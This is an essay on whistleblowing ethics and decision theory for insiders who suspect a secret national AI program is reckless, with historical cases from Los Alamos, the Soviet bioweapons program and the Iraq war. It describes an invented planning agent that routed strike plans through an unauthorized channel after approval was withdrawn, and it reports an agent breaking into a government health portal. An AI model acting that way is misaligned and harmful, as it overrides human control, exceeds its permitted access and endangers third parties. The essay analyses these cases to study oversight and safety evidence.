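# Acting on uncertain evidence that a national AI program is dangerous

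## What exactly is the researcher uncertain about?

A national AI program is AI development or use that a state runs, directs or contracts for in pursuit of national power. Much of this work is secret, and the people who do it tend to see only what their own task requires. Some come to suspect that the program is reckless. If they refuse to work on it or leak what they know, they may lose their career or their freedom, and a mistaken leak may hurt people the program never endangered. How sure they must be before acting is a question for the ethics of whistleblowing and for decision theory, and it resembles a much older question about soldiers who doubt that their war is just.

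Ruth, an invented researcher, works for a company that supplies an AI model to a classified military network. The model runs a planning agent, a system that carries out a long task step by step without waiting for instructions. Staff officers will use it to draft and update plans for air strikes. Ruth tests whether the agent stops when an officer withdraws approval. It stopped in 37 of 40 simulated runs, but in the other three it sent the plan onward through a second channel that nobody had told it to use. Ruth filed the result in the usual way. Six weeks later she has heard nothing, the deployment date hasn't changed, and none of the colleagues she is allowed to ask knows of a fix.

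Ruth's worry about the program is reasonable, but it may involve several beliefs, and she could be nearly sure of one while having very little idea about the others.

### National AI programs in 2026

In the United States, the national AI programs that outsiders know about mostly resemble Ruth's, in that companies build the models and the state pays to use them. The War Department, as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, has agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their advanced models on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". DefenseScoop (2026) reported the agreements on 1 May. They cover networks at Impact Level 6, which handle secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for a higher grade (Breaking Defense, 2026). Some of the eight companies were still settling contract details when the Pentagon announced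 the agreements.

Some of this work directly supports combat. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy memo that ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force. One of its projects, Agent Network, is meant to use AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to the strike itself. Infobae's *El Pentágono acelera sus compras de IA militar* (2026), citing an investigation by Wired, reports that companies can pitch a product in a video of at most five minutes and that, according to an official, the department had in several cases awarded a contract in under a week.

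The year's main dispute was over the terms of such contracts. Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using, insisted on safeguards against mass surveillance of US citizens and against fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department wanted the software for "all lawful purposes", rejected the terms and designated the company a supply chain risk, and the two sides went to court. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported, from a briefing by Pentagon research chief Emil Michael, that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by September.

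China's programs are different. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described national plans to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, science and government services. He said that Chinese policymakers are not trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across all kinds of mental work, though the country's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defense. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described more central planning, concluding that China gives away "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, as a deliberate strategy backed by state policy and capital. This is American lawmakers' account of a rival, so it deserves some caution. Still, a Chinese researcher could face Ruth's problem, probably with fewer places to take it.

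Another form, a single government-run project to build AGI, so far exists only as a proposal. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation, as MeriTalk reported. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the government might not need to nationalize any companies, because the Defense Production Act lets the executive control the supply of materials and facilities and compel companies to accept defense contracts. Lawyers dispute how far that power would extend in practice, and experts disagree about how likely such a project is.

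The US government had not taken over AI development by late 2026. At the end of October, Ackerman (2026) was still arguing for a state takeover in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. A month earlier, Gibbons (2026) had objected in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies were steering AI policy off course. The Pentagon renamed its AI office the "Super Intelligence Office" in November, but only the name changed and existing programs continue as before, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

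### What Ruth can do, and two ways to be wrong

Ruth has five options. She can stay and say nothing more. She can object internally, to her manager or through whatever channel her employer offers. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Google says it gives its staff channels for concerns. She can make an authorized disclosure by reporting the matter to someone legally entitled to hear it, such as an inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing inside a government department. She can refuse, by declining the work or resigning, without giving away any secrets. Two researchers left Google DeepMind in October 2026 after the company signed its Pentagon agreement. Or she can leak protected information to someone not authorized to receive it, such as a journalist.

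Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of suspected wrongdoing, so it includes both the visit to the inspector general and the call to the journalist. Quiet refusal isn't whistleblowing, because it discloses no information. Ruth can also take several of these steps in turn. She can withdraw an objection that proves mistaken, but she can't take back a leak.

Whatever the researcher does, she'll be acting on a credence, the probability she gives to a claim based on her evidence. Her credence that the program is reckless is 60% if she thinks this is about as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 60 red balls out of 100. The required confidence for an act is the lowest credence in recklessness that makes the act permissible or, on a more demanding reading, obligatory.

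Ruth can make two kinds of error. She raises a false alarm if she acts against a sound program, and she commits a miss if she fails to act against a reckless one. Neither error depends on how things turn out. If she keeps quiet about a reckless program and it avoids disaster for ten years by luck, that is still a miss. If she leaks information against a sound program and a freak accident destroys it a month later, she still raised a false alarm, even if the news coverage makes her look vindicated.

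### Four separate doubts

Ruth doesn't know how dangerous the agent is. By the usual statistical standard, three failures in forty runs fit a true failure rate of anything from about 2% to 20%, and that range doesn't account for any differences between a simulated officer and a real one. Better testing would only partly resolve this uncertainty. Hastings-Woodhouse describes AI model evaluation as a young science in which new abilities can surprise even the developers, and she quotes Anthropic's view that making advanced systems safe could be anything from very easy to impossible.

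Danger also depends on what the people who install a system let it access, which can be hard to establish. The War Department says that users of GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months. Yet an official with access to the platform told Vincent, "I can't build agents." They may mean different things by "agent", or some users may have tools that others lack. If informed people describe an unclassified system so differently, Ruth should hesitate to assume she knows what her own agent will be able to do on a network she has never seen.

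The researcher also doesn't know what safeguards exist. A mechanical lock between the agent and the strike system would make her three bad runs nearly harmless, and the engineers who built it would have had no reason to tell her. Contracts are not much easier to inspect. According to EconoTimes, The Information reported that Google's agreement permits any lawful government purpose, while the BBC reported limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Both reports may be correct, but a reader can't tell from them what would stop a misuse. Biddle (2026) recounts in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that The Intercept had to sue to get records of the labs' military dealings.

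Late in 2026, some safeguards had been promised but were not yet in place. In October, a new federal task force told AI labs to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, six companies that had signed a White House accord agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. They also aimed for a review by an independent board committee a month later. An insider who saw no auditor in November could infer very little from that, because the deadline had not yet passed.

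Even if Ruth learned that the agent is dangerous and that no safeguard backs it up, she still wouldn't know that the program is reckless. A program is reckless if it imposes a grave risk on others that the information available to its leaders doesn't justify, so she would also need to know what information they have. They might have figures showing that tired, rushed human planners hit the wrong building more often than the agent would, or intelligence about an enemy that makes delay worse than using a flawed system, or no such evidence at all.

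The word "available" matters because leaders may not have seen all the evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the technical teams who work directly with the models will be the first to know of a new risk, so the leaders may not know what Ruth found. But they could have read her report, and failing to read it doesn't make the program sound. Legality doesn't settle the question either, because "all lawful purposes" defines what the military may do with a model, and lawful conduct can still be reckless.

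The last doubt is whether acting would help. The Anthropic dispute is discouraging, because a whole company refused and the Pentagon went to its competitors. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake in any case, and the department now wants several, which leaves each supplier with less leverage. The refusal did cause the military delay and trouble. According to Ubiratã Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*, former officials and contractors told the BBC that Claude was deeply integrated into Maven, the Pentagon's system for organizing intelligence, and that the military kept using it until shortly before the announced end. One tester is far easier to replace than Claude was. But unlike a supplier that merely walks away, a tester who reports a fault provides information that a replacement may not have. This doubt affects what Ruth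 should do if the program is reckless, but not whether it is reckless.

### Reckless without being likely to fail

A program can be reckless even if disaster is unlikely, so whether Ruth expects a disaster doesn't settle whether the program is reckless. Suppose an airline skips an inspection to save money, which gives every flight a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing. The airline is reckless even though almost every flight will land, because a crash would be an enormous loss and the inspection is cheap. A much larger risk can be justified if the alternative is worse. For example, a surgeon may rightly perform an operation that has a 30% chance of killing an unconscious patient if the patient will certainly die without it. Whether a risk is justified depends on how large it is compared with the reasons for running it, so recklessness doesn't begin at any particular probability.

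Ruth's own case can be put in numbers. Let a catastrophe be an unauthorized strike in the first year of use that kills a great many people or starts a war. She is 80% sure that the fault would show up outside the simulation. If it would, she is 75% sure that no lock would catch it. Multiplying the two gives a 60% credence that the agent is both faulty and unguarded, and in that case she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. In the remaining 40% of cases the fault is an artifact of the test or the lock works, and the chance is 0.1%. Her overall chance of catastrophe is then:

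0.60 × 10% + 0.40 × 0.1% = 6% + 0.04% = 6.04%

The overall chance is therefore about 6%. Nearly all of it comes from the bad case, so the total depends mostly on how likely Ruth thinks that case is. If she were only 20% sure that the agent was faulty and unguarded, the overall chance would be about 2%. Her 6% also differs from a 6% risk that everybody has measured and agreed on, because one honest answer about the lock could raise it to 8% or lower it to 0.1%. That is a good reason to look for the answer before doing anything drastic.

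Ruth is now about 94% confident that there won't be a disaster in the first year. If she saw every document and learned for certain that the fault is real and that there is no lock, she would still be 90% confident of that. A rule that let her act only when disaster was more likely than not would therefore keep her silent whatever she found out. It would do the same to everyone in a program where the risk of disaster was serious but below 50%. "How confident must she be?" has to mean how confident she must be that the risk is at a certain level and that nothing the leaders know justifies it. The whistleblower provision in the US defense act for 2013, which Hastings-Woodhouse wants to broaden, fits this reading because it refers to a "substantial and specific danger", and a danger can be substantial without being likely to end in disaster.

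Ruth is 60% confident that the program is reckless only on two assumptions. The first is that nothing could justify a 10% chance of catastrophe. If she allows one chance in four that the leaders have a good enough reason, her credence in recklessness drops to 45%. The second is that the leaders know whether there is a lock. If they never checked and know no more than she does, the risk they are running, on the information they have, is about 6%, and that may be reckless even if there is a lock. So her credence could be well below 60% or well above it, depending on what the leaders have read and whom they have asked.

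## How much can one person see inside a secret program?

Ruth can't look up what the leaders have read or whom they have asked. Secret programs practice compartmentalization, dividing the work so that each person learns only what their own task requires. This limits what a spy or a careless employee can give away, but it also makes it hard for an honest employee to find out whether the whole program is safe.

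### From clearance to compartment

In the United States, access to secret information begins with a clearance. Investigators look into a person's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record, and officials then decide whether to trust them with information up to a certain level, usually Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The person signs an agreement not to disclose it. A clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets but doesn't entitle them to see any particular one.

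To see a secret document, a person with a clearance also needs a reason, which officials call need-to-know. Whoever holds the document has to judge whether the person asking for it needs it for their work. A general with a Top Secret clearance who is only curious about Ruth's agent should not be shown anything about it.

The most sensitive work goes into special access programs, which are open only to people who have a clearance and are on a list of names. Officials "read in" each person individually, often to only one part of the program. Someone with the highest clearance who isn't on the list may not know that the program exists. For a few programs, the department briefs only a handful of members of Congress.

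A contractor like Ruth's employer also needs its own clearance, and an attachment to its contract specifies which classified information its staff may handle. Ruth's company supplies the model, but a second firm may connect it to the network and a third may maintain the system that transmits strike orders, each under a contract that covers only its own part. Companies also keep commercial secrets, so the officials who know what the agent will be connected to may have little idea how Ruth's colleagues trained it.

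All this hides a lot from a technical worker. Another team may have run the agent four thousand times with serving officers and found no failures, or found three hundred. Ruth may not hear about those results, or about a lock. Intelligence about a rival's program goes to the people who decide on deployment and almost never to testers. Military lawyers may have approved the agent only on condition that an officer retypes every order, which would make a second channel nearly useless. They would have sent that opinion to their client, not to Ruth.

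It is easy to forget that somebody may have reported the second channel a year before Ruth did. The leaders may then have investigated and found it harmless, or they may have told the person to drop it. Ruth should worry less in the first case and more in the second, but in both cases it looks to her as if she is the first person to notice.

Missing information can therefore make a worker too worried or not worried enough. Ruth has seen a hazard, but she may be too worried because she doesn't know about a safeguard. The engineer who tunes the agent's map reading has watched it find every bridge in the test set and has never heard of the three bad runs. That engineer is far too calm if there is no safeguard.

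### Hamming checks the arithmetic

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the usual historical model for this kind of secrecy. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each worker to know only what the job required. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, many operators kept a dial's needle within a set range without knowing that their machines were enriching uranium.

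Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, was more open with its scientists, and new arrivals in 1943 heard lectures on how the weapon would work. Even there, people's concerns varied with their rank. Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that he arrived as a student without a degree and "worried about no big decisions", unlike the people above him.

Richard Hamming, a mathematician who later became famous for error-correcting codes, came to Los Alamos in April 1945 to program calculating machines. Shortly before the first bomb test, a man asked him to check some arithmetic. When Hamming asked what it was, the man said it was the probability that the bomb would ignite the whole atmosphere.

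Hamming (1998) recounts in *Mathematics on a Distant Planet* that he checked the sums himself and found them apparently correct. But he told the man he didn't know about the formulas for how readily oxygen and nitrogen nuclei capture particles, because there could have been no experiments at the energies involved. The man replied that he had wanted the arithmetic checked, not the physics, and left. Hamming paced the corridor, appalled that he was helping to risk all known life without knowing "much of an essential part". A friend asked what was wrong, heard the story, and said, "Never mind, Hamming, no one will ever blame you."

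Hamming was remembering a conversation from half a century earlier. According to Davis's *Richard Hamming*, the article grew out of a luncheon talk in February 1997. Hamming may have improved the wording in retelling the story, though it's easy to believe that someone in his job could check the arithmetic but not the physics.

The physicist Hans Bethe, who headed the division Hamming worked in, didn't share the worry. Horgan writes in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that he asked Bethe whether he had thought about the calculation when he saw the test. Bethe said no, he had been completely certain. His one fear was that the initiator, a component he had helped design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

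Bethe (2020) gives the physics in an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished after his death. A bomb contains a lot of inert material, so it heats its surroundings to temperatures far below those inside it, and nuclear reactions depend very strongly on temperature. He adds that the calculation assumes only well-explored phenomena. If he is right about that, the missing experiments that troubled Hamming didn't matter.

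Accounts differ on how much of this the physicists had worked out before the test. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that they already knew ignition was impossible when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it. Jason Matheny, director of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, claims in a message CSET published that the calculations proving this came only afterwards, and that by one account Fermi had thought the probability could be as high as 10%. Hamming's story is some evidence against Matheny's version, since somebody was evidently calculating the probability beforehand. Bethe was also much closer to the work than Matheny or Inside Science, although he too was looking back.

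Hamming's alarm was reasonable given what he had seen. He had found a real gap in the argument he was shown, and he could not know whether Bethe could fill it. But he learned of the danger only because he asked and the man answered. Under stricter secrecy, he would have found the sums correct and not worried, and his calm would have been even weaker evidence about the test's safety than his alarm was.

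He could learn very little from the request itself, because a careful laboratory would recheck its figures just before the test, and so would one whose leaders had lost confidence in those figures.

### What an unseen safety review is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change someone's credence. It is the probability of the evidence if the program is reckless, divided by its probability if the program is sound. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help tell the two apart. To update, Ruth converts her credence to odds, multiplies by the ratio and converts the result back to a probability.

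In her first month, before running any tests, Ruth thinks there is a 20% chance that the program is reckless, or odds of 0.25 (20 to 80). Nobody has shown her a safety review. For simplicity, we assume that every sound program has done a review and that a reckless one has none to show, so a worker in a reckless program is certain not to see one.

The strength of this evidence depends on how often a sound program would hide its review from someone in her position. If it would do so 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 100% ÷ 80%, or 1.25. Her odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.31, a credence of about 24%.

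It's easier to see why if we imagine a hundred programs like hers. Twenty are reckless, and none of their workers sees a review. Eighty are sound, and in 64 of those the worker doesn't see one either. Of the 84 workers who have seen nothing, 20 are in reckless programs:

20 ÷ (20 + 64) ≈ 24%

If a sound program would hide its review from her only 10% of the time, the ratio is 10, and just 8 of the 80 workers in sound programs have seen nothing:

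20 ÷ (20 + 8) ≈ 71%

The same missing document can be nearly worthless as evidence or can make recklessness more likely than not, depending entirely on how a sound program would behave, which a suspicious person is least likely to think about. Both calculations assume that a reckless program would have no review, so that assumption and the fact that Ruth has seen no review aren't enough to show that the program is probably reckless, though it's natural to reason that way.

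Ruth may not know which figure is right. If she thinks 80% and 10% are equally likely, she should average them to get 45%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.2 and a credence of about 36%. Averaging the two resulting credences instead would give nearly 48%, which is too high because having seen no review is itself some evidence that she works somewhere that hides a lot.

She can judge how often sound programs hide their safety reviews from what she and other testers have seen. If she worked on three earlier classified projects and saw the review each time, sound programs probably don't hide them from testers often. If no tester she has met has ever seen one on any project, she should stay close to 24%.

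Ruth also has to avoid counting one access rule as several pieces of evidence. She has seen no review, no legal opinion, no news of a fix and no record of earlier objections. If she gave each absence a likelihood ratio of 1.25 and multiplied them, her credence would rise from 20% to 38%. But if a single rule hides all four, then in most sound programs where she couldn't see one, she couldn't see the other three either. Together they should raise her credence barely more than one would alone. If her colleagues work under the same rule, their silence adds little for the same reason.

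### An incident nobody knew about

Ruth might take comfort from never having heard of an accident. An incident in Australia in 2026 suggests that she shouldn't take much.

OpenAI had given an experimental internal agent, which lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products, a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, it then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, at around four or five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time. It retrieved both public and non-public data.

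OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, almost two months after it happened. The company found it only because it had started reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The Australian government hadn't noticed the breach either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered an investigation that would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it.

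On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone there dealt with the message. OpenAI wrote that a review had found no evidence of access to credentials. By the end of the month, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It disclosed another case on 2 October, ABC News reported in *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

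If an OpenAI employee had asked colleagues on 1 July whether an agent had ever broken into a government website, the colleagues would probably have said no and believed it, because nobody had looked. This was a commercial company's internal training. In a classified program, where the work is divided up, even fewer people would have been in a position to come across the right log.

A quiet year is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose a reckless program has a 50% chance of a serious incident in a given year, and a sound one has a 5% chance. Ruth starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the program is reckless. If she would hear of every incident, a year without news should lower her estimate to about 12%. If she would hear of only one incident in ten, her estimate should fall only to about 19%.

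The breach also makes it harder to say what information is "available" to a program's leaders. In July, OpenAI's records contained traces of the break-in, but finding them would have required searching an enormous number of runs. Leaders who haven't searched can't always plead ignorance, but how hard the search would have been and whether they had any reason to start it both matter.

### Tests the government won't describe

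Outsiders had the same trouble in 2026 with the US government's own testing of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. In early August the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for reviewing these models before release. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writes that the administration had not disclosed the framework's contents, the participating companies or the legal basis. This is one side's account, because Allen was writing for Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that sued four federal offices over the matter on 1 September. In its complaint, Protect Democracy called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Berg, 2026, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*).

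On 30 October the government told the plaintiff that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that officials refused despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

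Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reports that the classified part is a set of benchmarks for deciding when a model counts as frontier. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to score above or below the threshold, so a sound testing program would almost always hide them. Their secrecy is therefore almost no evidence that the program is dangerous (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

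It's harder to explain why a sound program would hide the names of the companies or the legal authority. TecnoAndroid describes the framework as unclassified and reports a spokesperson as saying that unclassified material doesn't automatically go to everyone. But in October, officials cited the exemption for classified information as one of their grounds for withholding the framework. Perhaps only a few passages are classified, or perhaps the earlier description was wrong.

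This should make an outsider somewhat more suspicious, but it isn't very good evidence that anyone is imposing a grave risk. Hiding the program's legal basis suggests that the basis may be weak. Hiding the list of companies might suggest favoritism, as the plaintiff fears, or it might protect commercial information. Government lawyers also resist disclosure out of habit, even when a program is sound.

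Officials also hide different things from insiders than from the public. Federal testers can examine unreleased models with protections reduced or removed, and they presumably see their own results, but Ruth may not. If her company submitted the model her agent runs on, somebody in Washington might already know about the second channel. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House and the companies were working on secret safety measures, so she could be unaware of a safeguard as easily as a bad test result.

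### When secrecy should worry her

Kenny (2023), in *Constructing unknowers, destroying whistleblowers*, takes a much darker view of secrecy, arguing that organizations actively produce ignorance. In her view, leaders of national security bodies gain power by deciding what others may know, and only insiders can convincingly challenge a secretive organization's official story. She points to Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War that contradicted what the government had told the public, and to Katharine Gun and Edward Snowden.

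Kenny is probably right that wrongdoers in these bodies hide what they do, but the calculation about the missing review already accounted for that. It assumed that reckless programs never show a review, and it still gave 24% when sound programs were secretive too. Her examples are all people who exposed something, so they don't show how much a blameless program conceals. She also notes that these organizations classify more and more documents. That makes it easier to hide a scandal, but it also makes the next secret Ruth runs into more likely to be routine.

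A better test is whether the program follows its own need-to-know rule, which is supposed to give people everything their task requires. The rule allows a program to withhold intelligence about a rival from a tester, but not to withhold the description of a fix from the tester who has to check that the fix works. A sound program would rarely do the latter for long. Ruth's six weeks without news are therefore more worrying if she is due to retest the agent than if a government laboratory has taken over the job, so she ought to find out which is the case.

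A change in access can also be informative. If Ruth loses access to the test logs the week after she files her report, while everyone else keeps theirs, it is hard to think of a security reason. If the whole company loses access that week, the likely cause is a leak investigation or a new contract rule. A 2009 US executive order forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, which suggests that some officials had been tempted to do so.

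False statements deserve more weight than silence. Secret programs refuse to answer questions all the time, but a sound one has little reason to tell a cleared tester that a review took place when it didn't. Ruth would have to be sure the speaker knew the statement was false, since a manager can repeat something untrue in good faith.

She can also ask whether a review exists without asking what is in it. A sound program might hide the contents from her 80% of the time but still confirm 90% of the time that the review was done. Suppose 30% of reckless programs would also say yes, because they have a bad review or a manager willing to bluff. If her credence that the program is reckless again starts at 20%, a yes would lower it to about 8%, and any other answer would raise it to about 64%. She can therefore learn a lot from one permitted question, provided she asks someone who would know. A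 manager outside the compartment will say "not that I've heard" even if the review took three months.

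## What happened when insiders acted on partial knowledge?

Other insiders have had to judge secret programs on limited evidence, and in some cases later evidence shows how accurate they were. We can't estimate how often insiders are right from five such cases, because famous cases may not be typical. But we can check each part of what an insider believed, and insiders who were right about one part were often wrong about another.

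### Rotblat hears about the German bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos in January 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He had access to more information than most of the scientists there. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he recalls attending the laboratory's coordinating council, which was usually for heads of sections. He also lodged for a while with James Chadwick, who led the British scientists and passed him high-level intelligence. On one visit, Chadwick told him about strange German building work on the coasts of Normandy and Belgium, and asked whether the Germans could be planning to shell London with radioactive material. Rotblat calculated that they couldn't make enough of it.

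At dinner at the Chadwicks' house in March 1944, General Groves shocked Rotblat with a remark about the purpose of the bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from a 1985 essay, Rotblat writes that Groves said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies, though Rotblat admits that he may not have the exact words. In the 1989 interview, he remembered Groves calling this one purpose of the project, a much weaker claim that a general could make about a bomb intended mainly for Germany.

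He was also coming to doubt that a German bomb was a threat. The American effort was enormous and still unfinished, and he didn't believe Germany could do the same work with fewer resources while fighting a war. He told his interviewer that in October 1944 Chadwick passed on intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat concluded that he no longer had a reason to be there and asked to leave.

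Security officers responded with a dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He could show that the reported conversations were invented, because the agents had supplied dates that were easy to check. But he had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, which weakened his position. The officers let him go on condition that he didn't tell his colleagues why. He told them he was worried about his wife in Poland, which was also true, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He had refused to keep working on the bomb without leaking anything, but his silence also kept the news about Germany from colleagues who might have wanted to act on it.

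Rotblat was right about Germany, which had a modest reactor program and no serious effort to build a bomb. It is less certain when he learned this from Chadwick. The historian Martin Sherwin, who interviewed him, was surprised by the October date because the Alsos mission, an Allied team that searched captured territory for German atomic research, had found nothing conclusive by then. A 2005 note in The New York Review of Books, whose author had corresponded with Rotblat, connects Chadwick's news with the evidence Alsos found in Strasbourg in late November. But British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German program was making no real progress, and Chadwick headed the British mission in Washington, so he could well have known by October.

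Groves had the same British assessment in January 1944 and wouldn't rely on it. He accepted that a German bomb was unlikely but wanted every contrary report explained before he ruled it out. He and Rotblat may have disagreed less about the probability than about how low it had to be. Rotblat had to be confident enough to leave his own job, while Groves had to decide whether the Allies could ignore the possibility of a Nazi bomb. Staying uncertain was also convenient for Groves because it justified continuing the project.

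Rotblat could be sure from what he knew about Germany that his own reason for building the bomb was gone, but he couldn't be sure that nobody else had a good one. Some of his colleagues believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others wanted to see whether the physics worked before they argued about using the bomb.

It's also unclear how far that reasoning explains his departure. Brown (2025), Rotblat's biographer, writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* that the circumstances were "far more complicated" than the 1985 essay suggests, though "no less noble". Chadwick, for example, saw great advantages for British physics in having him back in Liverpool. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that Rotblat's own papers are inconsistent with parts of his account. This is a reason to be cautious about his motives and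 the exact sequence of events, but it doesn't affect what he got right about the Germans.

### Alibek visits the Americans

Ken Alibek knew far more about his own program than Rotblat knew about the Manhattan Project, but he was wrong about the enemy's program. In *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, Alibek (1998) told a congressional committee that he had spent four years as first deputy director of Biopreparat, the civilian arm of the Soviet biological weapons program, overseeing about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then expanded its program.

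Even so, Alibek didn't see everything. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes a 1988 meeting where he calculated how long it would take to produce enough anthrax for a missile with ten warheads. Until then, he had never met anyone from the unit that loaded the weapons. The officers didn't say which cities they would aim at, and he didn't ask. He doesn't remember thinking at all about the fact that they had just sketched a plan to kill millions of people.

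Alibek later said he had believed that the United States had a secret program like his. His country had signed the treaty and was violating it on a vast scale, so he would have found it naive to assume the Americans were complying. But this was only weak evidence of what the United States was doing. The belief also made his work seem defensive, which gave him a reason not to look at it too closely.

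In December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet delegation that toured American sites, including Fort Detrick in Maryland, the army's former center for biological weapons, and Pine Bluff in Arkansas, where it had produced them. He saw defensive research and buildings that had not been used for weapons work in years, and he concluded that the American program was over. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report accusing the Americans. He resigned and in 1992 fled with his family to the United States, where he gave officials their first comprehensive picture of the Soviet program.

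How much Alibek's guided tour of American facilities should have changed his mind depends on how easily his hosts could have hidden a program. He testified that the Soviets hid the evidence as best they could when American and British inspectors visited their facilities in 1991. The Americans could have done the same. Suppose he was 90% confident before the tour that they had a hidden program, and was certain to find nothing if they didn't. If they could conceal a real program from him half the time, finding nothing should lower his confidence only to about 82%. If they could conceal it just 5% of the time, his confidence should fall to about 31%.

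These figures are invented, but Alibek was probably closer to the second case. He knew what an anthrax plant needed and had helped plan the concealment of Soviet work on smallpox, so he was about as hard to fool as any visitor. A diplomat on the same tour would have had much less reason to change his mind.

Later evidence supports Alibek's new view. President Nixon ended the American offensive program in 1969, and nobody has since found a secret successor close to the Soviet program in scale. In 2001 *The New York Times* revealed some American biodefense projects that critics thought came too close to the treaty's limits, but these were small. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat and historian of the Cold War, argued in 2000 that American intelligence had used double agents to persuade Moscow that the program was continuing in secret. If he was right, this deception may have led some Soviet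 leaders to believe in an American program.

That would give the leaders a better excuse, but it wouldn't make their program sound. They preferred diseases with no vaccine or cure, and where a treatment existed they wanted strains that resisted it. Alibek contrasted this with the old American rule that researchers could work only on agents that had a vaccine or treatment. A rival program could justify vaccines, detectors and perhaps some kind of deterrent, but it's hard to see how it could justify tens of tons of smallpox. Alibek's mistake about America therefore helped keep him for seventeen years in a program that was probably reckless whether or not the Americans had one too.

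### Wilkie and the case for war

In March 2003 Australia was about to join the invasion of Iraq. Andrew Wilkie was an analyst at the Office of National Assessments (ONA), which combined intelligence from many sources into reports for the prime minister. He worked mainly on transnational problems such as people smuggling, but he had also written an assessment of what a war would do to Iraqi civilians, and he could read much of the reporting on Iraq.

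Wilkie concluded that Iraq's weapons program was disjointed and contained, its army was weak, and there was no strong evidence of active cooperation with al-Qaeda. He thought the government was exaggerating the threat. He also feared that an invasion would push Saddam Hussein to use his chemical or biological weapons or pass them to terrorists.

He resigned on 11 March, nine days before the invasion, and explained his reasons to the journalist Laurie Oakes. He went beyond quiet refusal by publicly accusing the government of misusing intelligence. But he disclosed his conclusions, not classified documents, and the government didn't prosecute him. It replied that he hadn't been one of ONA's Iraq analysts. Three months later a newspaper columnist attacked his forecasts using the classified humanitarian assessment, which someone else had evidently leaked.

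Ruth would probably hear the same reply as Wilkie, that she wasn't in the part of the organization that knew. That reply is a fair reason to ask what the specialists have seen, but it doesn't show that they have seen anything reassuring, and in Wilkie's case they hadn't. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons and had ended its nuclear program in 1991. The American commission on the 11 September attacks found no operational partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

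Two Australian inquiries looked at how the government and its agencies had handled the intelligence. A parliamentary committee, which reported in March 2004, compared ministers' statements with assessments from ONA and the Defence Intelligence Organisation. It found that the assessments, taken together, did not support the government's argument that Iraq had large quantities of weapons of mass destruction and posed a grave threat. It added that Australian ministers had been more measured than their American and British counterparts.

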